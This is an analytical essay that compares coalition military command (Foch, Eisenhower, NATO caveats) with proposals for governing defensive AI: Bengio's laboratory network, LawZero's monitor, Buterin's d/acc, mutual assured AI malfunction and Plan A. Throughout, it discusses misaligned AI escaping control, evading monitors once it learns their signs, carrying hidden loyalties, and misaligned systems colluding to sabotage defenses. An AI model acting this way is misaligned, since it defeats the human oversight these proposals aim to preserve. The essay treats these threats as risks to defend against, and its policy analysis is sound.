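Historians describe Foch's authority differently. Neiberg writes that Foch could not issue direct orders and that his only real power was to send troops from a general reserve to threatened parts of the front. DiDomenico describes him ordering Haig to defend Amiens and Pétain to keep the two armies in contact. The difference may be small in practice, because Foch could tell a commander what to do but could not dismiss him for refusing. Haig and Pétain tested him early by limiting the troops they made available.

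Foch therefore spent much of his time visiting commanders and persuading them. *Foch's Style of Supreme Command* (Grieco, 2023) quotes him comparing himself to the leader of an orchestra with English basses, American baritones and French tenors. Every man had to play when he raised his baton, "or else he must not come to my concert". When the Germans attacked in Flanders in April, Haig asked for more reserves. Foch sent some but held others back in case of a third offensive elsewhere. Haig could hardly have made that choice, since he was responsible for only one of the armies.

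The American commander, John Pershing, had refused to let the British and French use his soldiers to fill gaps in their units, and President Woodrow Wilson supported him. In the crisis, Pershing sent a division at Foch's request and six more by the end of June. Persuasion worked partly because everyone could see how close the Allies were to defeat. It had begun to work before Foch had any authority. On March 25 Pétain offered 15 divisions to close the gap, and by the next day's meeting he had found 24. Milner thought this was probably because Clemenceau had pressed him.

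Success made the governments more cautious. According to Neiberg, they wanted Foch to win battles but not to decide when the war should end, whether Allied troops would cross the Rhine or who should surrender for Germany. They treated these as political decisions and kept them for themselves.

Among the Central Powers, joint command came much closer to domination. Austria-Hungary suffered a series of defeats early in the war, and from 1915 German officers took direct command of some of its units. Germany then dominated the strategy of both countries. Austria-Hungary remained sovereign but could not do without German help. Among the Allies, France had the largest army on the Western Front but could not win without the British and Americans. Foch therefore had to take their objections seriously, which gave Haig's right of appeal its force.

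### Eisenhower's headquarters

In the Second World War, the Western Allies gave General Dwight Eisenhower a stronger version of Foch's position. Political leaders set the main goals at their conferences, and the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee of senior British and American officers, turned them into instructions. Eisenhower decided how to carry these out in his theater. His headquarters was much larger than Foch's, and officers from several countries worked in it together.

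Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, treats this as the model of a unified command, in which one person can give orders to every unit and expect to be obeyed. The armies were still separate, with their own regulations, promotions and discipline. Neiberg adds that Eisenhower, like Foch, left authority with national commanders as often as he could.

Eisenhower's position also let him settle some political arguments. When Winston Churchill wanted to invade the Balkans, Eisenhower refused to divert landing craft from the invasion of France, and Churchill let the matter drop. But the landing craft belonged to the United States, as Morey points out, so Eisenhower's title was only part of the reason he prevailed.

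A weaker ally could still resist Eisenhower. In January 1945, he planned to withdraw from Strasbourg to shorten his line. Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, feared German reprisals against the city's people and ordered French troops to defend it. The French relied on American weapons, uniforms and fuel, and Eisenhower threatened to cut off their supplies. De Gaulle replied that he might stop the Allies from using the French railways their armies depended on, and Eisenhower changed his plan.

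### NATO's degrees of command

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) has turned these wartime bargains into standard categories. Its members decide how much authority to transfer each time they assign forces to an operation.

| Degree of authority | What it allows | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Everything, including discipline, promotion, supply and withdrawal | The country that sends the force |
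| Operational command | Giving units missions, moving them, and splitting or regrouping them | A NATO commander, if the country agrees |
| Operational control | Directing units in specific missions, usually limited by function, time or place, without splitting them up for separate use | A NATO commander, if the country agrees |

Suppose a country sends a battalion of 600 soldiers to guard a border region. A NATO commander with operational command could send one of the battalion's companies to join another country's brigade. A commander with operational control could move the battalion around the region as the mission required but would have to keep it together. Pershing wanted a similar arrangement in 1918. Tactical control is narrower still and lets a commander direct a force locally during a particular task.

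No NATO commander has full command of another country's troops. The members are still unequal, since the United States has supplied much of the alliance's money and weapons, and NATO's supreme commander in Europe has always been an American. But a member can leave the command structure without leaving the alliance, as France did in 1966 before returning in 2009.

### National caveats

Even after transferring operational control, a government may forbid certain uses of its troops through restrictions called national caveats. During NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999, some governments would not let their pilots attack targets in cities or fly over certain regions. Morey recounts that General Wesley Clark, the NATO commander, had to assign aircraft to places where their governments allowed them to fight, and that some national commanders refused orders that went beyond those restrictions.

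Caveats became a bigger problem in Afghanistan, where NATO led an international force from 2003 to 2014. Germany kept most of its troops in the relatively calm north, and other countries restricted night operations or required approval from home before their soldiers could move to another region. When heavy fighting broke out around Kandahar in 2006, commanders in the south struggled to get reinforcements. At a summit in Riga that November, France, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed that their troops could help allies elsewhere, but only in an emergency. More than 150 Canadian soldiers died in the war, compared with fewer than 60 Germans, although Germany had more troops in Afghanistan for most of the war. Caveats explain only part of the difference, because Canada had also taken responsibility for one of the most dangerous provinces.

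This is the drawback of letting every member keep a veto over its own forces. But without caveats, some governments would probably have sent nobody. A commander can also plan around caveats that governments declare in advance. Suppose that ten national contingents each have an independent 10% chance of having to refuse a mission. A plan that needs all ten has only a 35% chance of getting them (0.9^10), but a plan that needs any eight has a 93% chance. The veto is therefore tolerable if the coalition has forces to spare. It is much more dangerous if one refusal leaves a gap that an attacker can use. For example, a misaligned AI might be able to escape into the one country that had not disconnected.

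### Does unified command win wars?

In *Organizing for performance*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020) studied 480 major land battles in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They defined a coalition as forces from different countries or armed groups fighting side by side in the same battle. At least one coalition fought in 178 of the battles (37%), including 36 of the 49 since 1990. In a slightly larger version of the dataset, with 492 battles, coalitions won almost 54% of the time and sides that fought alone won 45%.

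That difference is between sides that had partners and sides that had none, so it is not evidence for unified command. In the same data, coalitions without American forces did no better than sides fighting alone, so much of the advantage may come from American strength rather than from having partners.

Cappella Zielinski and Grauer argue that a command structure has to suit what each partner contributes, so that it uses those resources well and discourages partners from leaving the fighting to others. On this view, more centralization isn't always better. In October 1914, the Allies in Flanders agreed to split command, with Sir John French leading the British troops and Foch leading the French. Their forces were so mixed that neither side could issue an order without the other's approval. This worked better than Joffre's earlier attempt to command everyone, though most soldiers would consider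 it a terrible arrangement.

Practice also seems to matter. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently fought together won nearly 60% of their battles, compared with 40% for the rest. Partners who have fought together may also be the ones that get on well or won last time, so experience may not explain the whole difference. But governments would be unwise to try out a joint command against AI for the first time during an attack.

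Morey's *Centralized command and coalition victory* (2020) tests centralization more directly and finds that the odds of victory rise as states surrender more control to their coalition. His 2018 conference draft covers wars between states since 1816, counting each side in a war as one case, for a total of 188 cases. He sorted the coalitions by how far they had centralized command, and accounted for who started the war, the balance of power, and the number of states and democracies on each side.

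| Command arrangement in the 2018 draft | Coalitions | Predicted chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 21% |
| Separate commands following a common plan | 3 | 33% |
| Joint command by a committee or by two or more commanders | 10 | 49% |
| Unified command | 17 | 63% |

The trend looks steady partly because the model assumes each step up has the same effect on the odds of winning. Only three coalitions had separate commands, so the data contain little direct information about them. When Morey dropped the assumption, unified commands kept a clear advantage, but the estimates for the other two types became lower and less certain. The difference between a unified command and no coalition was statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Chance alone would produce the gap between unified and joint commands about 45% of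 the time. The draft therefore gives coalition members, who must choose between one commander and a committee, little reason to prefer one commander.

### Why the winners may look more centralized

Some of the reasons states choose a particular command arrangement also affect who wins. Partners that trust each other are more willing to share a commander and would probably fight better together even without one. A very powerful member may insist on a single commander and also supply most of the strength that wins the war. Both effects would make unified command look more useful than it is. Desperation could make it look less useful, since states that centralize only when they are losing may be defeated anyway.

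Morey recorded each coalition, with one exception, at its most centralized point, which could create another bias. The Western Allies of the First World War therefore count as a unified command, although Foch led them for less than eight months of a war that lasted more than four years. A coalition that collapses in the first months never has time to centralize, so its defeat counts against looser arrangements.

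The resulting error could be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 coalitions, 40 lose before they can adopt a unified command. Half of the remaining 60 adopt one, and both halves win two thirds of their wars. Unified command makes no difference here, yet the coalitions that adopted it win 20 of 30 wars (67%), while the rest, including the 40 early losers, win 20 of 70 (29%).

Foch also fits the theory poorly. Morey requires a unified commander to be able to send orders directly to all the coalition's units, and on Neiberg's account Foch could not. If Neiberg is right, one of the most famous victories under unified command is evidence for a weaker arrangement, in which one person could see the whole front, control the reserves and persuade everyone else.

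Mahoney (2023), in *How Friends Fight*, questions whether the military effectiveness of unified command produces the political conditions for success. After the armistice in 1918, the Allies' interests diverged, and their partnership had begun to break up by the time American troops left the Rhineland in 1923.

### Why command did not become rule

Foch directed millions of soldiers from several countries but never came close to ruling any of those countries. His job was to defeat the German army. His authority was limited to the Western Front, and he had no say over taxes, courts or elections. The agreements of 1918 had no expiry date, but their purpose largely disappeared when the fighting stopped, and soldiers and voters wanted the armies to come home.

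The time limit is the least reliable of these restraints. Domestic emergency powers often outlast the emergency, and NATO's command structure has existed for more than seventy years. It has not become a government, which suggests that other restraints matter more.

One safeguard is that the forces stay national. Their own countries recruit, pay, promote and punish them, so an illegal order has to pass through officers who answer to somebody other than the coalition commander. In June 1999, Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered Michael Jackson, the British general in charge of NATO's troops in Kosovo, to block the runways at Pristina airport before Russian reinforcements could land. Jackson refused because he thought this might start a war with Russia. London supported him when he appealed, and the order was not carried out.

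Governments can also withdraw their forces. The Dutch government fell in 2010 in a dispute over keeping troops in Afghanistan, and the troops left that summer. Withdrawal can be selfish and damage an alliance. In the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, Bolivia's president withdrew his best soldiers from the coalition because he feared a coup at home if he lost them. But a commander who knows that members can leave has to keep their consent.

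### A commander without national troops

A coalition commander might instead direct AI systems that search networks for intruders, shut down infected data centers and control drones. The governments could still give the commander a narrow purpose, but enforcing it would be harder because a machine might carry out an order before anyone like Jackson saw it. Geography would also give less protection, since an army on the Somme cannot also occupy London, but software with access to one country's networks may be able to reach another's within seconds. AI systems also would not tire of a war and want to go home as soldiers do, so their authority would need to expire unless the governments renewed it.

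The forces would stay national only if states deliberately arranged it. Each state could run its own defensive AI on its own computers, under its own staff, and lend the commander something like operational control. The commander could then give the systems tasks within an agreed mission, but could not retrain them, copy them or merge them with another country's. Each state would keep the right to change its models' weights, which would correspond to full command.

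Many states could not do this without help, because a few companies in the United States and China make the most capable models. A state that relied on a foreign model would be closer to Austria-Hungary's position than to Britain's. It might own the computers, but it would depend on someone else for improvements and could not be sure that the model had no hidden loyalty to its maker.

Recalling its forces gives a state leverage only if the commander loses something as a result. If four states supply 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a coalition's strength, the commander loses 40% of the force when the largest member leaves. If the commander's own AI systems instead provided 90% of the strength and the four states supplied the remaining tenth in the same proportions, the commander would lose only 4% and would have much less reason to listen to that member. States could regain some leverage by keeping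 control of chips or electricity, much as de Gaulle controlled the railways.

The right of appeal may also be too slow. Haig could consult London within hours, but an attack by AI might be over in ten minutes. If an appeal suspends the order, one government can stop the defense, and if the order stands during the appeal, the answer may come only after the damage is done.

Caveats may adapt better to machines than appeals do. A government could specify in advance that its systems will not shut down hospitals, attack computers abroad or act against its own officials, and software could check every order against that list in a fraction of a second. The commander would know from the start what each contingent would refuse, which NATO's commanders in Afghanistan did not always know. But the list can cover only what governments foresee, and probably nobody who drafted caveats for Kosovo thought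 of the runways at Pristina. Governments could accept that risk for actions that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a network for an hour, and let the commander act at once. They would have reason to keep a national officer in the chain of command for actions they could not undo, such as destroying a data center or attacking another country's systems, even if that slowed the response.

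## Several independent laboratories and defenses in place of one

Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so a state that wants to run its own defensive AI has few suppliers to choose from. If several countries had public laboratories that built defensive AI, no single supplier would have a monopoly. Governments could also protect people more directly, with secure software, cleaner air and early detection of disease, so that even a very powerful AI would struggle to overcome everyone at once.

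### Bengio's network

The fullest plan for such laboratories is in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. He worries about what he calls rogue AI, powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them. Regulation should reduce this danger, but some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies may neglect safety to stay ahead, and criminals will ignore the rules. Bengio therefore wants a "Plan B" of defensive AI that is smarter than the rogue systems it has to stop.

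A group of democracies would develop it together, under these rules:

- Each laboratory would be an independent nonprofit organization, although governments would provide most of the money.
- Its only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. It could not use AI to seek military or economic dominance.
- The laboratories would share their results with each other but keep many of them from the public, including any discovery that made AI more capable.
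- They would pass on safe and useful by-products, such as advances in medicine, to universities and companies.
- An umbrella organization would coordinate them and set safety standards. It might also pool compute and some of the funding.

The umbrella organization would work with a body that represented all countries, including undemocratic ones, and set safety standards for everyone. Bengio suggests a link with the United Nations, partly to keep a few rich countries from gaining power at the expense of poorer ones.

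Bengio rejects for-profit laboratories because their investors would want growth. A company might hide a discovery from its rivals, or neglect a safer design that sold badly, such as an AI that cannot act by itself. Governments have a different conflict of interest, since they could use the AI against foreign competitors or political opponents at home. He wants the member states to negotiate the funding together so that they can rule out such uses.

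### How equal laboratories could check each other

The plan depends on the laboratories having similar capabilities. If one of them created a rogue AI, Bengio expects it would face several good AIs at least as capable. If democracy collapsed in one member state, the other members would have comparable AI to balance the new regime's.

Shared research alone would not produce this balance, because capability also depends on compute. Suppose five laboratories know the same methods and each has 20% of the network's compute. If one goes rogue, the other four together have four times as much compute. But if the largest laboratory has 60% and the others have 10% each, a rogue AI that controls the largest has one and a half times as much compute as the others combined. The umbrella organization could even out the shares by owning the compute, but whoever captured that organization could then cut off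 every laboratory.

Nobody knows how small the gap between laboratories would have to be for their AIs to defend against a misaligned one. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote AI 2027, fears in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month gap seemed fine because a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

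The other members would also have to notice the problem and be willing to act against an ally. A democracy can erode gradually, and its partners would keep sending it their results while they hesitated. Even if they eventually stopped sharing, the regime would keep what it had already learned.

Bengio assumed that rogue AIs would probably be based on recently published research, which a secret network could surpass. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 came mainly from an unreleased model inside OpenAI. To match a system like that, the network would have to keep up with the unpublished work of the richest AI companies.

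### What governments have built so far

Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (December 2025) describes three kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors could cause destructive chaos, strong actors could concentrate power, and humans could lose control to rogue AIs. Because these risks are global, Bengio argues that societies should manage transformative AI as a global public good. In an earlier talk, summarized in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he said that markets and geopolitical rivalry alone should not decide its future. A measure against one of the three risks can make another worse. Secrecy about dangerous methods, for example, hinders terrorists but gives more power to whoever holds the secrets.

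Nobody has built the network. The closest effort is LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop "Scientist AI", a system that would monitor other AI agents and limit what they can do. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

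LawZero resembles one laboratory in Bengio's plan, funded by two democracies, Canada and Germany. But it has no equal partners that could check it or take over if it failed, and its funding is small compared with that of the leading AI companies. A monitor could help detect misaligned AI and perhaps block some of its actions, but it would not give Canada and Germany the balancing power that Bengio described in 2023.

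National interests also play a part. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". He and his German counterpart discussed LawZero and their support for Cohere, a commercial AI developer, when they met in November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). LawZero can still be independent, but Bengio wanted more funders partly so that no government's interests would dominate.

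### The arithmetic of redundancy

Several laboratories are useful as backups only if they fail for different reasons. If each defender fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, three defenders will all fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1^3).

Now suppose that a shared flaw defeats all three at once in 5% of cases. If each still fails 10% of the time overall, it must also fail independently in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3, or about 5.01%, which is 50 times the risk without the shared flaw.

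| Number of laboratories | No shared flaw | Shared flaw in 1% of cases | Shared flaw in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

In the last column, the second laboratory cuts the risk almost in half, and the others reduce it very little further. If two laboratories became different enough to halve the risk of a shared flaw to 2.5%, their joint risk would be about 3.1%. No number of laboratories could reach that level while the risk of a shared flaw remained at 5%, so money for a third laboratory might do more good if it were spent on making the first two less alike.

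Shared flaws are likely because AI developers have so much in common. In the replies to Kokotajlo, Abram Demski argues that even thousands of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. An AI can also come to behave like another by training on text the other wrote. Suppliers overlap too. LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to it in July 2026. Nvidia also supplies many of the developers whose agents LawZero hopes to monitor, so a hidden weakness in Nvidia's chips or software could affect both the monitor and the systems it watches.

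Bengio's plan could make this problem worse. He wants the laboratories to try different approaches but share their progress so that none gets far ahead. When one finds a better training method, the rest will want to copy it, and they would copy any flaw it contains too. The network could share warnings and safety tests immediately while asking at least one laboratory to keep using different data and methods. That laboratory might be less capable, but it would be a better backup.

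The calculation also assumes that a defender that fails does no harm. If failure means that a laboratory's own AI goes rogue, and one rogue AI is enough to cause disaster, three independent laboratories that each have a 10% chance of failure raise the total risk to about 27% (1 − 0.9^3). Critics make the same objection to having several AGI projects. The added risk is a reason for the laboratories to prefer monitors and other limited tools to superhuman agents that could act by themselves.

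### Protecting people without a center

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts less trust in any AI laboratory. He advocates decentralized defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up the development of technologies that protect people without putting one authority in charge of everyone.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this idea to the ending in which Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

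Buterin thinks cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so these measures would cut that to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. But if cleaner air only halved transmission, each case would still lead to about 1.7 more. Constant testing for unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it harder for a disease to spread unnoticed.

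He is similarly optimistic about computer security. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug finder, the attacker will win at first, but if software developers have one too, they can fix the bugs before releasing their programs. For this reason, he is wary of opposition to open models. The Stimson Center criticizes restricted access to Mythos on similar grounds. To help people resist manipulation, he wants them to have AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own devices, starting with politicians and officials if there isn't time to reach everyone.

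These defenses would work only if local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't disable every country's defenses at once, and it doesn't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

Buterin describes his approach as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". A powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it against the people it was meant to protect, but it could do much less harm with a building's air filter. He also warns that building one dominant AI would leave humanity without countermeasures if that AI were misaligned. Even so, he thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the best way to slow dangerous AI, and he insists that it not exempt armed forces. His approach therefore reduces the need for a central defender but still requires states to agree on some rules.

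### One successful attack is enough

The case for a monopoly over offense-dominant weapons rests on the claim that defenders must stop every kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. If defenses against ten kinds of attack each have an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% (0.95^10). Each defense would need about a 99.5% chance of holding to raise that to 95%. If each defense has a 95% chance of holding, an attacker that can try only one kind of attack, and doesn't know which defenses would fail, has a 5% chance of succeeding, but a superintelligence might be able to find a defense that would fail in advance.

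Kokotajlo agrees with much of Buterin's essay, including his warning against relying on one dominant AI, but doubts that protecting potential victims can replace policing. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks the world's most powerful AIs must themselves be aligned. In the ending Buterin criticizes, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy AI to put on people's devices.

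Demski adds that the defensive technology would come from AI. If all the best systems were misaligned and working together, they could leave out whichever defense would stop them, or build it badly. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the best defensive projects and treating any good idea the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thinks people would disagree about whether such an omission was suspicious, much as they disagree now about whether an AI company is doing enough. Davidson's check seems worth doing because it takes little effort, but it can reveal only omissions that human experts would recognize.

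People may also fail to build defenses that are technically possible. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of psychosis caused by chatbots before such cases appeared. A country that blocked every intrusion into its networks could also still lose a war to a much larger army of robots.

Defenses that eventually fail can still give people time to respond. Suppose that each infected person infects three others every five days. New cases then grow from 100 every five days to a million every five days in about six weeks. If cleaner air and faster testing halve the number of people each person infects, the same growth takes about 16 weeks. That gives scientists ten more weeks to develop a vaccine and governments the same time to find the source.

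Buterin also argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if it expected even a partial failure. For example, suppose its present position is worth 60% as much to it as total control, and it would lose everything in a failed attack. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. Defenses that lower that chance from 95% to 50% would deter it, even though they would fail against half of actual attacks. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon would have much less to lose, so the same defenses might not deter it.

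Buterin and Kokotajlo think slower AI progress would leave more room for defense. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also require more transparency from AI laboratories and spread power across more companies and countries.

### Secret laboratories and public accountability

Bengio wants the laboratories to keep their defensive methods secret because a rogue AI could read published research and design an attack that evades them. Buterin wants protective technology to spread widely so that no one is defenseless against the leader. The better policy depends on the defense. An air filter works equally well if the attacker knows its design, and so does software mathematically proved to be free of certain errors. But a monitor that looks for particular signs of deception may become useless once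 an AI learns what those signs are. The laboratories could publish the designs of filters and secure software while keeping the monitor's methods secret.

Even then, the laboratories should not count on keeping secrets for long, because a leak becomes more likely with every person who knows them. A defense that fails once its design is known would need a replacement ready.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to control the laboratories, because journalists and outside scientists could not tell whether a laboratory was obeying the ban on seeking dominance. China could not tell either, and it might treat a secret Western program to build the world's smartest AI as a threat regardless of the program's rules. The other laboratories would know the most, but they might be reluctant to expose a partner because they needed its results and its disgrace could cost all of them their funding.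 The laboratories' independence would protect them from a government that wanted to misuse them, but it would also reduce voters' influence over them.

In 2023 Bengio warned that if only a few laboratories could work on the most dangerous systems, the people in control might have too much power. LawZero has a board to help with such questions, which according to Fortune (2026) include whom to work with, how to share the research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". But LawZero appointed the board itself, so its members do not answer to Canadian or German voters.

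The laboratories could publish much of what the public needs to know while revealing little to an attacker. This includes their budgets, how much compute they use, the rules their AI must follow and at least a summary of every serious incident. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the rest and report to the member states' parliaments. Some inspectors should come from other member states, because a government that had taken over its own laboratory could probably control its own inspectors too.

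## Enforcement by mutual vulnerability in place of a central enforcer

Inspectors can report that a laboratory has broken the rules, but someone still has to make it stop. A world agency strong enough to stop a great power would frighten everyone else. Nuclear-armed states have restrained each other for decades without such an agency, because each could retaliate against the others. Two proposals apply similar reasoning to AI by leaving each power able to disable its rivals' systems.

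### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that mutual vulnerability already restrains states from bidding for AI dominance. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that makes such a bid can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a reason to act whether or not the state can control its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping control might let the state dominate everyone else.

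Rival states could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think no state could reliably prevent this. Missiles can reach any data center above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, which gives saboteurs more time. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and admit inspectors who can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services.

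Enforcement by mutual vulnerability needs no treaty or central body, but each government would be enforcing an unwritten rule and deciding for itself when a rival's project had become intolerable. A government that mistook ordinary research for a bid for dominance could start a war.

### Plan A, step by step

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 under a treaty with mutual vulnerability built in. Unlike *AI 2027*, the scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived soon after 2030.

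In the plan outlined in *Executive summary*, each country first declares its AI computing infrastructure. All training of new models then stops while governments negotiate, and resumes under common rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explains those rules in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Companies would publish their training methods and the activity logs from the data centers where they train their models. They would keep the weights and some of the data secret. Because companies could copy each other's methods, dozens of them around the world would catch up with the leaders.

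**Monitored compute.** Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers, which governments could declare and inspect. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in each data center and a jointly verified facility that could run checks without exposing private data.

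Under one proposal, the United States and China would each build their new data centers within the other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, each power could seize the other's data centers, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first to keep them from being captured. The aim is to get rid of the chips without firing missiles at anyone's home territory.

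**Chips that need permission.** New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because a government might find a way around either one.

The plan calls this threat mutually assured compute destruction. The threat covers only chips built after the deal. Each country would keep a protected reserve, or "cold storage", roughly equal to the compute it had before the deal, so if the deal broke down, the world should return to where it started.

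A consortium of states would agree on which training methods to ban, but each government would regulate its own companies. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by another of the plan's authors, argues that public research makes a global regulator unnecessary, because national regulators could all see the same evidence and each other's rules, and negotiate until the rules matched. Unlike a joint multinational AI project, the consortium would leave AI training to separate companies.

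### Why its authors expect it to spread power

Kokotajlo expects control over AI to become the main source of power, so he most wants to avoid one giant population of AIs that answers to a few people. Plan A would put comparable AI in the hands of many companies in several countries. Publishing the training process would also make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty. He compares this to the ingredient list on food, which means people no longer have to take the company's word for what's in it, though it doesn't guarantee that the food is healthy.

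The threat to destroy compute would be hard to use for domination. Vitalik Buterin, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points out that the threat would let a few powers shut down AI for everyone. He thinks this concentrates power much less than a switch that lets its owner disable opponents and exempt itself. The American export controls of June 2026 were closer to such a switch, since they targeted foreigners.

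Spreading AI more evenly could also increase the risk of a global dictatorship if the deal fails. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, worries that the plan would help China catch up in both compute and algorithms, giving it a better chance of winning the race if the deal then failed. He thinks a Chinese win would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

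Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%, and Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* reports a colleague's estimate that a deal of this kind has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 6.7% a year if the risk is constant. The form a breakdown would take therefore matters a great deal.

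### Dry tinder

Davidson is sympathetic to the plan but thinks it could make a breakdown much more dangerous. The deal would hold back AI software from about 2030 while companies kept adding compute. He compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. Compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

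| Year of breakdown | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

These figures use the whole world's compute, but a country that broke the deal might have only its own. In the scenario, the American share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, so American compute grows about 4,400-fold. By the same rule, an explosion would be about 350 times faster, and a year's progress would still take only about a day.

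Secret projects would also have more compute. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If that were still possible in 2040, the project would have 50 times as much compute as the entire world had in 2030. Monitors would have to account for a growing percentage of chips just to keep the danger constant.

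Banned software would add to the problem, because companies would publish new methods even if the consortium thought them too dangerous to use. A government or company that broke the deal could then adopt all the banned methods at once.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson grants that a faster explosion adds little danger if the ordinary race was already 99% likely to end in extinction. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the plan could create the danger it was designed to avoid.

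### Would anyone carry out the threat?

If an intelligence explosion takes only a day, others have little time to notice it. Kokotajlo expects rival companies and foreign governments to spot dangerous research almost immediately, because they would be reading the public logs as they appeared. Davidson is less confident, since a violator could tamper with the monitoring equipment and might have millions of expert-level AIs to search it for weaknesses. If others took several days to detect the violation, the violator might already have superintelligence, or have copied its weights and methods elsewhere.

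Destroying the data centers could also take too long, because the violator might have disabled the remote shutdown and sent troops to defend the buildings. A third leading power would complicate enforcement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would presumably be within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, so the United States could not stop a European project without trusting China to help.

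Davidson worries most that a government would detect a violation in time and still do nothing. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear could keep each side from punishing a violation, because the violator would destroy the other side's data centers in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario's 2040, it has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%, but if only the compute in cold storage survived, the United States would have ten times as much as China.

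Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, because he wants governments to destroy each other's compute only to stop something they fear even more, not over a dispute like a tariff.

A simple calculation shows when that reasoning fails. Let *p* be the chance that a violation leads to catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *q* the chance that destroying the compute would prevent it, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of losing the compute. A government should carry out the threat only if

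*pqL* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and destruction always works. The government should act if it thinks catastrophe is more than 20% likely. If the violator has an even chance of escaping with its weights, the threshold rises to 40%. If the economy also depends on AI so heavily that *C* is 60, the threshold becomes 120%, so the government should never act.

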